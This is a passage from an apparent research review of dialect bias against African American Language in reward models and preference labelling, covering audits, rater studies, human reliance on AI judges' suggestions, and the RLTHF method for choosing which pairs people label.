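AAL speakers had checked both sets of rules in earlier work. Three speakers judged the grammar rules, and a majority found each rule's results acceptable in at least 91.4 percent of cases. Linguistics students who speak AAL rated social media posts with the new spellings 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

The rules sometimes turned one word into another when applied to long, formal answers. Mire and colleagues print examples in which "types of financial crimes" became "tops of financial crimes" and "manage" became "manned". A reward model that marks down "manned" is penalizing an error, and a rater who speaks AAL might do the same. Even where the spelling is accurate, few people would write a page of financial advice with every word spelled as they pronounce it.

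Judging by the classifier's scores, the translated answers are a rather poor sample of AAL. The better responses had an average AAL score of 0.06 before translation and 0.10 after, while the human-written AAL texts averaged 0.39. Part of that difference reflects the kind of text, because the classifier was trained on tweets and even the WME rewrites of the tweets and speech scored 0.19.

A useful control would be to add the same number of meaningless spelling changes to the WME answers. If the reward models penalized those changes as much as the AAL translations, the audit would have measured a penalty for unusual spelling. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) ran a similar control on language models answering reasoning problems, but not on reward models. Accuracy fell more when the questions were in AAL (3.09 points) than when they contained random character changes or were in another language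 (0.04 to 1.23 points).

A preference for WME is also not necessarily an error. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less desirable than a standard-English one on qualities such as trustworthiness. To measure how far the reward models' preference for WME exceeds that of AAL speakers, researchers would have to ask AAL speakers to choose between the same answers that the models scored. Mire and colleagues recommend collecting human-written pairs of this kind.

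### The same answer under two prompts

In Elle's own audit of reward models, the effects were much smaller and less consistent. The audit covered ten models from three developers, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It used 1,200 reasoning problems on algorithms, mathematics, logic and planning, each written in both WME and AAL. For each problem, every model scored the same correct answer twice, once after each version.

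Eight of the ten models scored the answer significantly differently depending on the dialect of the problem. Five scored it higher after the WME version and three after the AAL version. The largest effect, in an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, works out to 0.42 standard deviations. Across all ten models, the answer scored higher after WME on algorithm problems and higher after AAL on logic and planning, with no clear difference in mathematics. No task-level effect exceeded 0.25 standard deviations.

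Elle's results may seem to contradict those of Mire and colleagues, but the two audits measured different things. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to the four combinations of question and answer about the landlord:

| | Answer in WME | Answer in AAL |
|---|---|---|
| Question in WME | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Question in AAL | 1.4 | 0.9 |

In their fixed-prompt tests, Mire and colleagues compared the scores within a row. The WME answer scores higher by 0.6 in the top row and 0.5 in the bottom row. Elle compared the scores in the first column, where the gap is 0.7. Adding 1 to both scores in the bottom row affects neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal policy. It leaves the gaps within the rows unchanged, but changes the gap in the first column from 0.7 to −0.3.

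Preference data from single prompts can't determine the gap that Elle measured, so it isn't surprising that the gap's sign varied across models and tasks. In two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, the average gap was +0.41 for the one trained from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and −0.19 for the one trained from the instruction-tuned version. Elle describes this as a reversal of the dialect bias, but it could equally be a change in the constants, with no effect on which dialect the reward model favours in an answer.

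The gaps confirm that most of the models respond to the dialect of the question, but they are not evidence for or against the finding that reward models favour WME answers. To check that finding on newer models, a researcher could have Elle's ten reward models score answers in both dialects to each prompt.

### Dialect words in isolation

A separate test in *The Dialect Tax* avoids the problem by using one prompt throughout. Elle asked "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward models score words and word fragments as answers. Some appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in the WME texts, such as "calculate" and "regardless". The dialect words scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on average.

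The test also covered other dialects, using texts generated by a rule-based system. The average lead over WME words was 0.40 standard deviations for Singaporean English, 0.44 for Chicano English, 0.24 for AAL and 0.14 for Appalachian English. It was only 0.03 for Indian English, where one Skywork model based on Gemma clearly favoured the WME words.

These words aren't translations of one another, so the difference may have little to do with dialect. "Calculate" is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a reward model might prefer "lil" because it sounds friendlier. The result does rule out one simple explanation for the penalty on AAL answers, that reward models lower the score whenever a dialect word appears. Elle concludes that context matters more than vocabulary. But the audit has no scores for whole answers in Appalachian, Chicano, Indian or Singaporean English,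 so it can't show how a reward model would treat a user who asked for advice in one of them.

### What can be traced to an AI judge

If AI judges were the main source of the preference for WME, reward models trained on AI labels should favour it more than those trained on human labels. Mire and colleagues list public training datasets for 13 of their 17 models but don't say who labelled the data, so the models can be sorted only roughly. Two were trained on versions of UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from an AI judge. Two others were trained on mixtures of UltraFeedback and human-labelled data, including Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. None of the 13 can be confirmed to have been trained on human labels alone, so there is no human-only group to compare with the others.

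The table gives results for these four models and for two more that share a training mixture. A positive d means WME scored higher.

| Reward model | Base model | Training data | Accuracy change in AAL (points) | d, answers to AAL prompts | d, human-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 DPO | Llama 2 7B | UltraFeedback | −5 | 0.45 | −0.49 |
| Llama 3 Tulu 2 | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | −6 | 0.72 | −0.03 |
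| FsfairX | Llama 3 8B | Ten datasets, human and AI labels | −2 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| OffsetBias | Llama 3 8B | The same ten and one more | −5 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| RM-Mistral | Mistral 7B | Mixture A | −2 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Gemma baseline | Gemma 2B | Mixture A | −2 | 0.34 | −0.17 |

On answers to AAL prompts, the two models trained on UltraFeedback have d values of 0.45 and 0.72, and the two models with mixed labels fall between them. The two UltraFeedback models also differ in base model and in method. One is a DPO-tuned policy that scores a response by how much tuning changed its probability, and the other is an ordinary reward model. Any of these differences could hide an effect of the labels or be mistaken for one.

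Auditing more reward models wouldn't by itself separate the effect of AI labels from the effect of the texts being labelled. Datasets with AI labels often contain different prompts from those with human labels, and responses written by different models. A reward model might favour WME because of the texts it learned from, even if a person and an AI judge would have labelled those texts identically.

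The last two rows of the table come closer to a controlled comparison. RM-Mistral and the Gemma baseline are listed with the same training mixture, so the base model, its size or the training settings, rather than the labels, must explain why RM-Mistral's preference for WME is more than twice as large. FsfairX and OffsetBias, which share a base model and most of their data, have almost the same preference on translated answers. OffsetBias was also trained on a dataset designed to reduce judges' biases, yet it favoured WME more than FsfairX did on the human-written texts. These comparisons are only suggestive, because there is just one of each kind.

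These models may also have learned little about dialect from the labels, in either direction. A model can learn a preference between dialects only from pairs that mix them, and AAL seems to be rare in preference data. Mire and colleagues ran their classifier on up to 30,000 examples from each dataset and found average AAL scores of 0.05 to 0.08 for the 13 models' training data, about the same as for the original WME answers in RewardBench. These averages don't rule out a small number of AAL texts. If WME texts average 0.06 and AAL texts 0.39, a dataset with 1 percent AAL texts would average 0.063. But if mixed pairs are scarce, much of the preference for WME probably comes from elsewhere, such as the base model.

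### What the base model brings

Language models predict AAL less well than WME even before any preference training. Elle measured how well nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families predicted the reasoning problems in each dialect. All nine did worse on AAL, with an average extra loss of about 0.56 nats per token, which means they typically gave an AAL token a little over half the probability they gave a WME token.

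Part of the reason is probably that the models are trained on little AAL. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that AAL makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major training datasets. It attributes some of this scarcity to filters that remove AAL disproportionately.

Familiarity with WME doesn't always lead a model to choose it, however. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, WME continuations were less surprising than AAL ones to all six language models, even after a passage in AAL. But the models' choices varied in a multiple-choice test. After an AAL passage, Phi-4 chose the WME continuation 59.9 percent of the time, Gemma 3 chose the AAL one 63.4 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 split almost evenly. Reward models built on different models from this group could therefore start out with different dialect preferences.

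Preference training can reduce an inherited difference, as Christian and colleagues found for words about achievement and relationships. They tested their own Llama- and Gemma-based reward models every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the first test and narrowed over the next few. It levelled off about a third of the way through training, without closing.

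The researchers then varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of pairs grew, but it took roughly 100,000 or more to largely close it. The source of the data made little difference. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs, and two reward models that a different team built on Llama and Gemma showed a large gap after more than 630,000. That team's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may also have preserved its preferences.

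The 100,000-pair figure can't be used as an estimate for dialect, because ordinary preference data contain many comparisons that bear on achievement or relationships but few that bear on AAL. If one pair in 1,000 mixed AAL with WME, 100,000 pairs would include 100 useful ones. A few thousand pairs chosen for their dialect could be more informative than a much larger general dataset.

Christian and colleagues also measured how far model families were from each other, not how far they were from what people prefer. If Llama and Gemma both started with the same penalty on AAL, the gap between them would start at zero, and this kind of test would miss the penalty.

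### Covert bias before and after preference tuning

Some researchers have tested the tuned policy instead of the reward model, and measured how it judges speakers instead of their writing. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that language models associated AAL with strongly negative stereotypes even when the text didn't mention race, which is a covert bias. When the text did mention race, the same models were much more positive about African Americans. Training on human feedback didn't reduce the covert bias, and it could widen the gap between the models' covert and overt stereotypes.

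Hofmann and colleagues worked with existing models, which differ in much more than their feedback training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, instead tuned models themselves and measured covert bias before and after. They put a tweet into a sentence such as "He says '…'. He is" and recorded the probability of various personality traits as the next word. For each trait, they averaged

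log[ p(trait | AAL tweet) / p(trait | WME version) ]

over all the tweets. A positive score means that the model associates the trait more with AAL. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the AAL version of a tweet and 0.001 after the WME version, that tweet contributes 0.69.

Before tuning, Llama 3 8B associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAL, and neutral traits with WME. Barnhart and colleagues tuned it on Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness and harmlessness data using DPO and ORPO, which need no reward model, and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that does need one. The pattern remained after all three methods, and also when training lasted three epochs instead of one. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which DPO also hardly changed.

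After DPO, Llama's trait scores rose by 0.175 on average, making traits about 19 percent more likely after an AAL tweet relative to its WME version. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on example answers before DPO, the rise was only 0.053. These averages combine favourable and unfavourable traits, so a rise doesn't show whether the model became more or less prejudiced. The pattern across traits is more informative, and it barely changed.

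Barnhart and colleagues also tried preference data in AAL, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate 74,806 examples from the Anthropic data. They tuned one model on the translations alone and another on an equal mixture of translated and original examples, but the bias remained in both. The AAL-only data would be a weak remedy in any case, at least for the dialect of a model's own answers, because no pair compared AAL with WME. Pairs that mix the two dialects, labeled by people who judge both fairly, would be a better test.

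More extensive tuning had a larger effect, but the result was not clearly better. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, but it associated nearly all of them with WME. Barnhart and colleagues had the resources only for a lightweight method that updates a small set of added weights, so full training might have changed their models more.

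The RLOO run used OffsetBias as its reward model, which Mire and colleagues had also audited. In their audit, OffsetBias scored WME answers above AAL ones whichever dialect the prompt was in. Yet tuning Llama on its scores left the covert trait pattern largely unchanged. The reward model's dialect preference may still have reached the policy, because the trait test measures what the model associates with a speaker, not which dialect it uses in its replies. Llama's answers to these prompts during training were also probably nearly all in WME, so OffsetBias would seldom have had an AAL answer to penalize. A direct test would start with a policy that often answers AAL speakers in AAL, tune it with OffsetBias, and count how many of its replies are still in AAL.

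## Studies of human raters: whose judgment corrects the machine's

The derivation assumed that human raters are indifferent between equally good answers in AAL and WME, so their ratings could correct a judge that favours WME. Real raters may favour WME too. They may also copy the judge's choice when they can see it, or ask a chatbot which answer to choose. In each case, the human labels correct less of the bias than their share of the dataset suggests.

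### How people rate text in AAL

The main evidence comes from research on offensive language, in which people rated single tweets instead of choosing between two answers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two public datasets of tweets. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American Language (AAL), the more likely crowdworkers were to label it "offensive" in one dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35). A classifier trained on the first dataset labelled 46 percent of the inoffensive AAL tweets offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in white-aligned English.

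AAL tweets in these datasets may also have differed from the others in content, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment in which three separate groups of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated the same 1,351 tweets. Each tweet received five ratings from each group. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for AAL tweets.

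| What raters had | Could offend anyone (%) | Offends the rater (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Tweet and its dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Tweet and a prompt about race | 30.1 | 18.0 |

The extra information reduced "yes" answers to the first question by 22 to 29 percent. On the second question, only the prompt about race made a statistically significant difference. These results show that raters' labels depend on what they know about dialect, but don't show which labels are right. Sap and colleagues point out that some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that 75 percent of their workers were white. The study didn't compare the ratings with those of AAL speakers.

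Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked which raters find African American Language (AAL) offensive. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts, five of which were in AAL without swearing. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAL, some of which were vulgar. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters judged each of the 571 posts.

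In the larger group, no belief or identity significantly predicted how offensive people found the AAL posts. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the posts racist, but the correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. In the smaller group, conservative and traditionalist raters found the AAL posts more offensive. They may have been reacting partly to swearing, because they also rated vulgar posts without AAL more harshly.

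Black and white raters did not differ significantly on the AAL posts. Only about 83 of the 641 raters were Black, so the data are consistent with a difference of up to roughly 0.37 standard deviations. But the result is a reason not to recruit by race alone. The 2019 paper also notes that many African Americans don't use AAL in every context, or at all.

Beliefs mattered much more for hateful content. Raters with more racist beliefs tended to find anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). The choice of raters could therefore change what counts as harmless when such posts are labeled.

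Neither study asked people which of two answers was better. Mire and colleagues suggest that raters who perceive AAL as obscene may carry that reaction into preference labels, but they didn't test this. No published experiment seems to have tested the dialect instructions on preference pairs. The findings probably apply most directly when raters must choose the less harmful response, because that question is close to the one about offence.

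### Seeing the judge's answer first

If raters see an AI suggestion before they answer, their labels can move a long way toward it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes such as "vaccine hesitancy" to excerpts from community conversations. For the main dataset of 200 excerpts, some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text labelled AI-generated, or already highlighted in the form. Five people judged each excerpt.

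The table shows the average share of GPT-4's suggestions that the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the theme | No suggestions shown (%) | Suggestions shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40 | 81–87 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24 | 56–65 |
| All 5 | 8 | 28–38 |

At the usual threshold of three out of five, raters who saw the suggestions accepted roughly 70 to 80 percent of the ones that unaided raters would have left out. Knowing that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions didn't make raters faster, though raters who saw them also had to answer an extra question about them.

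Some of the shift may have been an improvement, because a person choosing from 20 themes can overlook one that fits. But the suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude. The number of excerpts in which a majority of raters found "basing decisions on data" was 4 without the suggestions and 19 with them. When Schroeder and colleagues tested GPT-4 against the assisted labels, its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels had not changed. A developer who checks a judge against raters who have seen its verdicts will overestimate the judge's accuracy in the same way.

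Themes are partly a matter of opinion, but *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with right answers. In it, 2,784 people checked carbon emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Raters caught 82 percent of the mistyped numbers and about 77 percent of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the accounting rules. A judge's preference for WME or for length is probably harder to spot than a typing mistake, because a rater has to know what the judge should have ignored.

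Raters with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% of raters made no meaningful difference. When raters had to supply the correct figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so accuracy did not fall. Every rater saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much better or worse they would have done without one.

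Asking people for an independent answer first doesn't stop them from moving toward the AI's answer. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made an estimate, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final one. On average, they moved about half the distance to the AI's number, so an expert who began at 40 and saw 60 would end near 50. They moved toward the AI's estimate whether it was better or worse than their own.

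The study had no group that saw the AI's estimate from the start, so it doesn't show whether answering first made the shift smaller. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) has indirect evidence that order matters. People saw an arbitrary number either before or after the background information, then estimated a quantity. On a scale where the arbitrary number is 0 and the true value is 100, their estimates averaged 51 when the number came first and 68 when it came after the information, so they were closer to the number when people saw it first. The effect on preference labels could differ from the effect on numerical estimates. The safer practice is to store the rater's first answer and use it as the human label, because no later suggestion can change it.

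### Why confirming a ranked list is not a rating

Raters who see a pre-ranked list can infer from its order which answer is supposed to be best, even if the list doesn't mention an AI. They can accept that order with one click, but changing it takes more effort and perhaps a written reason.

Suppose a judge ranks the WME answer first in 70 percent of pairs where people would be indifferent. If raters assess half the pairs independently and accept the judge's ranking for the rest, the final labels will favour WME 60 percent of the time, the same as if the developer had mixed equal numbers of AI and human labels. The dataset would still record every label as human.

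Adding raters doesn't solve this if they all see the same list. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between raters can then overstate quality, and cite earlier work in which people made more systematic errors with machine suggestions than alone.

People may also endorse a verdict they would not have reached themselves. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and labeled it their choice. The participants did not report 91 percent of these 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" even though it called Lucifer a planet.

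The page displayed only one response, so participants had to remember the other, and 40 percent of them showed some awareness of the swaps. A rater who could see both answers would probably notice more. Still, the experiment shows that a rater can give a plausible explanation for a verdict without having compared the answers and preferred the one it favors. Requiring raters to justify each confirmation may therefore do little to make their confirmations independent.

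### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rating can also come from an AI without the developer's knowledge. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) used keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarize scientific abstracts. They chose a task that a chatbot does easily.

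The newest evidence suggests the practice is much rarer across online research generally. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, another crowdwork platform, with 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Workers used ChatGPT for 1 percent of the submissions. Although 68 percent of the workers had used it at least once, 5 percent of them accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

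This doesn't show that AI use has fallen since 2023, because the platforms and tasks differ, and Sehgal and colleagues found no trend over time. Their estimate could miss some AI use because they observed only ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. But it could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because they studied only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

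The 1 percent figure also isn't a rate for preference labelling. About half the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but the study doesn't report how common such tasks were among all submissions. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer tasks, and comparing pairs of long answers can take a long time.

The effect on a dataset depends on how many supposedly human labels come from a chatbot. In the earlier table, with a human share of 50 percent, the judge's bias multiplied the odds of a WME answer by 58 at β = 0.1. If 1 percent of those labels came from a chatbot with the same bias as the judge, the factor would be 60. If 40 percent did, which is within the 2023 range, the true human share would be 30 percent and the factor about 315.

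A low average could also hide heavy chatbot use in a small group of raters. If ten people rate all the pairs in AAL and one of them uses a chatbot for every answer, a tenth of the labels on those pairs come from AI, even if the rate for the whole dataset is 1 percent.

Such labels are hard to detect. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text responses reported seeing ones written by a language model. They most often recognized these by their style, but a click on A or B has no style to recognize. Rules against AI don't deter everyone either. Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the instructions prohibited AI for 60 assisted submissions on Prolific, and researchers paid for all 60.

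*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), in which people rated posts about well-being, combined a ban with other safeguards. The researchers blocked known browser agents, flagged raters who copied text, and included three attention checks in every 30 posts, discarding a rater's work on the batch after two failures. Flagging copied text is useful for preference labels because a rater who uses a chatbot has to give it both answers, although a screenshot would avoid the flag. Because a few workers account for most chatbot use, tracking each rater across many tasks should help more than checking single responses.

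### Three questions about an answer in dialect

Suppose a user asks the landlord question in AAL, and raters compare a reply in AAL with one in WME. If most choose the WME reply, the label doesn't show why. They may have misunderstood the AAL reply, found a mistake in its advice, or thought a chatbot shouldn't use AAL. In all three cases, a reward model trained on that label could learn to penalize AAL.

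A developer can separate these reasons by asking about each one. People who know the dialect should judge whether the answer is understandable. In AAL, "he be keeping deposits" means that the landlord regularly keeps deposits, not that he is keeping them now. A rater who misses this may overlook a pattern that matters to the tenant's case. AAL speakers can also spot text that no speaker would write, such as the rule-based translations that turned "types" into "tops".

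A fluent speaker who knows nothing about deposits can't judge the advice, because its quality depends on tenancy law. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that breaks each response into short claims and links similar ones. A developer could use such claims to compare the advice without its dialect. In a test with 160 crowdworkers, the interface raised agreement with existing human labels by 4.7 percent, and by 6.4 percent when raters were unsure, but each comparison took 18 seconds longer. The interface also fades claims that its software rates as less relevant, so raters are again shown an automated judgment. Shi and colleagues say that it isn't suited to judging tone or style.

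The people who would receive an answer should judge whether they want it in AAL, because knowing the dialect isn't enough to decide that. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that used AAL did no better than standard-English ones, even among AAL speakers, but in spoken conversations participants preferred a chatbot with an African American voice. The participants were rating other people's conversations, so they may have felt differently about being addressed in AAL themselves.

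That result doesn't justify a general penalty on AAL. An AAL speaker may understand the AAL reply, consider its advice sound and still prefer WME from a chatbot, perhaps because the AAL seems like an imitation. Another may prefer AAL. Sap and colleagues note in their 2021 study that perceptions of AAL vary within the Black community, so one AAL speaker can't represent the rest.

### Majority labels or recorded disagreement

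Taking the majority choice of several raters works well when there is a right answer and the raters' mistakes are independent. If each of five raters has a 70 percent chance of spotting the wrong legal deadline, the majority will be right 84 percent of the time. Majority voting also limits the influence of a careless rater and produces a single label per pair, which is easy to store and train on.

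Recording only the majority choice also exaggerates real differences in taste. Suppose 60 percent of AAL speakers prefer the AAL reply to the landlord question. If five speakers vote on each pair, the AAL reply wins 68 percent of the time, and with 25 speakers it wins about 85 percent. The reward gap between the two replies grows from 0.41 to 0.77 and then to 1.7, although nobody's preference has changed. Keeping every vote would preserve the 60 percent.

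The majority in a general pool may not represent dialect speakers. If one rater in ten speaks AAL, and the others choose the AAL reply only 30 percent of the time, a majority of five raters will choose it in about 20 percent of pairs. Sap and colleagues consider majority votes inadequate for judging offensive language and recommend modelling how ratings vary with raters' identities and beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite work in which models that preserved individual raters' perspectives could outperform majority-vote models on subjective tasks.

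Keeping the disagreement costs more, since every pair needs several ratings and a record of who gave them. It also doesn't by itself produce a policy that suits everyone, because an ordinary reward model gives each answer one score and so learns the average preference of the pool. To satisfy both the 60 percent and the 40 percent, the developer would need information about each user, such as a stated choice of dialect.

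For dialect data, the two methods can be combined. A majority can decide whether a deadline is wrong, while separate votes record whether speakers want the answer in AAL. Disagreement about the deadline suggests that someone needs to check the law, whereas votes may split on dialect because users want different things.

### Collecting a usable rating

To get independent ratings of the landlord pair, a developer has to hide the judge's verdict, its ranking and the source of each answer from the raters. Each rater sees the two answers in random order and submits a choice that nobody can overwrite. If the developer wants raters to review the judge's verdict afterwards, it should record their second choice in a separate field. Some of the pairs must also come from outside the judge's ranking.

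A short test would establish competence in AAL better than a question about race. Candidates could explain what several AAL sentences mean and pick out unnatural ones, and other AAL speakers could write the questions. This would admit fluent speakers of any race and exclude people who know AAL only by reputation. The rating instructions should name the dialect, given how much that information changed the ratings in the 2019 experiment. Having a small group of raters work without the label could show how much it matters.

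Repeated ratings are needed most where people differ. Participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the existing human labels on only 56 percent of pairs, so a single human rating can be unreliable even when no AI is involved. Wu also trained reward models on a preference dataset with 30 percent of its labels reversed. Reversing labels on the closest pairs eliminated nearly everything the models would have learned, while reversing them on the clearest pairs eliminated little. Tao and Li found that errors on near-ties did little harm, but their small model mislabelled only some near-ties, whereas Wu reversed them all.

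Second and third raters are also most informative on close pairs. When one person disagrees with the judge, either could be wrong. If four of five qualified raters independently choose the other answer, the judge is more likely to be wrong. If they split three to two, people disagree, and treating the majority's choice as the truth would count the judge as wrong on a question that has no single answer.

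## Experiments that send selected pairs to human raters

Independent ratings by qualified people cost too much to collect for every pair, so a developer has to choose which pairs people see. If the developer chooses at random and the judge is right about three-quarters of the pairs, about three out of four human ratings will only confirm the judge's label. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to find the pairs that the judge probably got wrong. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, report that their method, RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), matched full human labelling with human labels for only 6 to 7 percent of the pairs.

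### How RLTHF chooses pairs

The method runs in a loop:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a short description of the task and of what makes a response good.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels. In the experiments this was a version of Llama 3.1 8B.
3. The reward model scores both responses in each pair. The developer subtracts the score of the response GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose, and sorts the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the reward model strongly agrees with the label, and a negative gap means that it prefers the other response.
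4. The sorted gaps form a falling curve with two sharp bends. Pairs before the first bend count as reliable, and pairs after the second count as doubtful.
5. If the first bend is at a gap of +3, the method flips the label of every pair with a gap below −3 without asking anyone. People then label a batch of pairs, starting at −3 and working back up the list.
6. The next training set contains the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels with the larger gaps. It leaves out AI labels near the second bend. This filter is strict in the early rounds and looser later.
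7. The developer trains a new reward model on this set, sorts all the pairs again and repeats the process. After the last round, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

The automatic flips assume that a label contradicting the reward model's strongest patterns is almost certainly a mistake.

Xu and colleagues ran the loop on a random quarter of each dataset, because the same number of human labels achieved more there than when spread over all the pairs. Each round used human labels for 4 percent of that quarter, or 1 percent of the full dataset. The 6 percent figure is therefore the total for six rounds, which covered 24 percent of the quarter. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 6 percent is about 9,700 of the 161,000 training pairs. In TL;DR, a set of 93,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries, 7 percent is about 6,500 pairs.

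These labels carry far more weight than 6 percent because each is counted four times. They make up more than half of the examples used to train the final reward model, even if the filter removes nothing. In the earlier dilution example, each human label counted only once.

### Which part of the method raised accuracy

On test pairs from HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7 percent accurate, while the reward model from RLTHF reached 89.6 percent with 6 percent human labels. On TL;DR, GPT-4o's labels were 78.8 percent accurate, and the reward model reached 88.0 percent with 7 percent human labels. The final reward model then relabelled each full dataset, and new reward models trained on the relabelled data reached 91.8 percent on HH-RLHF and 89.6 percent on TL;DR.

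Human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped little. Xu and colleagues report that with human labels on 6 percent of pairs, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per label as random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. This implies that labeling random pairs raised accuracy by about one percentage point on HH-RLHF and less than two on TL;DR.

A further experiment makes it doubtful that better selection explains the whole difference. The researchers started from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini and switched off parts of the method. The table gives the reward model's accuracy at the start and after five rounds.

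| Version of the method | HH-RLHF (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start, AI labels only | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| No human labels | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Selected human labels, no repetition or filtering | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Full method | 87.7 | 83.7 |

Carefully selected human labels, each counted once among unfiltered AI labels, gained 0.8 and 1.3 points, about as much as random labels. The random baseline, as described, simply added human labels to the AI ones, without repetition or filtering. RLTHF therefore differs from it in selection, repetition and filtering. A run with randomly chosen human labels, repeated four times among filtered AI labels, would show how much selection contributes, but none of the reported baselines does this.

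The other settings mattered less. Repeating the human labels eight times worked worse than repeating them four times, probably because the model overfitted to a few thousand pairs. Collecting the human labels over several rounds instead of all at once improved accuracy by up to 4.2 points by the fourth round. With GPT-4o mini as the first judge instead of GPT-4o, the initial labels were 2.6 points less accurate on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points less accurate on TL;DR, but once people had labelled 10 percent of the pairs, the two versions were within half a point of each other.

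### What stood in for the human raters

Xu and colleagues collected no new human ratings for these experiments. When the method called for a human label, they took it from the existing dataset, after changing many of the labels. According to an appendix, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped the labels on pairs where the model gave the higher score to the response people had rejected. This changed 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth for all their experiments.

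If all the human labels that disagreed with the reward model were flipped, the ground truth is that model's choice in each pair. The test pairs were separate from the training pairs but were scored by the same standard. The 89.6 percent accuracy would then measure agreement with a reward model trained on human labels, and a perfect score would mean agreeing with the original raters on only about 75 percent of the pairs. The "6 percent" counts the answers that RLTHF looked up, but producing those answers took the full set of human labels.

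The researchers flipped labels because both datasets are known to contain many careless ones, which tend to fall among the doubtful pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Using the original labels would have penalized the method for mistakes that fresh, careful raters might not make. To check that the flips helped, the researchers used DPO to tune one policy on the flipped HH-RLHF labels and another on the originals. The first beat its starting model in 55.7 percent of comparisons, and the second did so in 51.0 percent.

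But real raters disagree on close pairs, as the previous section showed, while a reward model labels a given pair the same way every time. Its choices are also unusually easy for another reward model to learn, especially if both are built on Llama 3.1 8B, the only reward-model setup in the appendix. With real raters, some of the selected labels would be wrong, and RLTHF would repeat each wrong label four times. A developer would therefore probably need more than 6 percent, though these experiments don't show how much more.

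### The effect on the tuned policy

Xu and colleagues also used DPO to tune a small Qwen model on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each tuned model's responses with the starting model's on 4,000 test prompts from each dataset. They chose Claude instead of the usual GPT-4 because a GPT judge might favour models trained on GPT labels.

| Labels used for tuning | Wins on HH-RLHF (%) | Wins on TL;DR (%) |
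|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human labels, after the flips | 55.7 | 60.2 |
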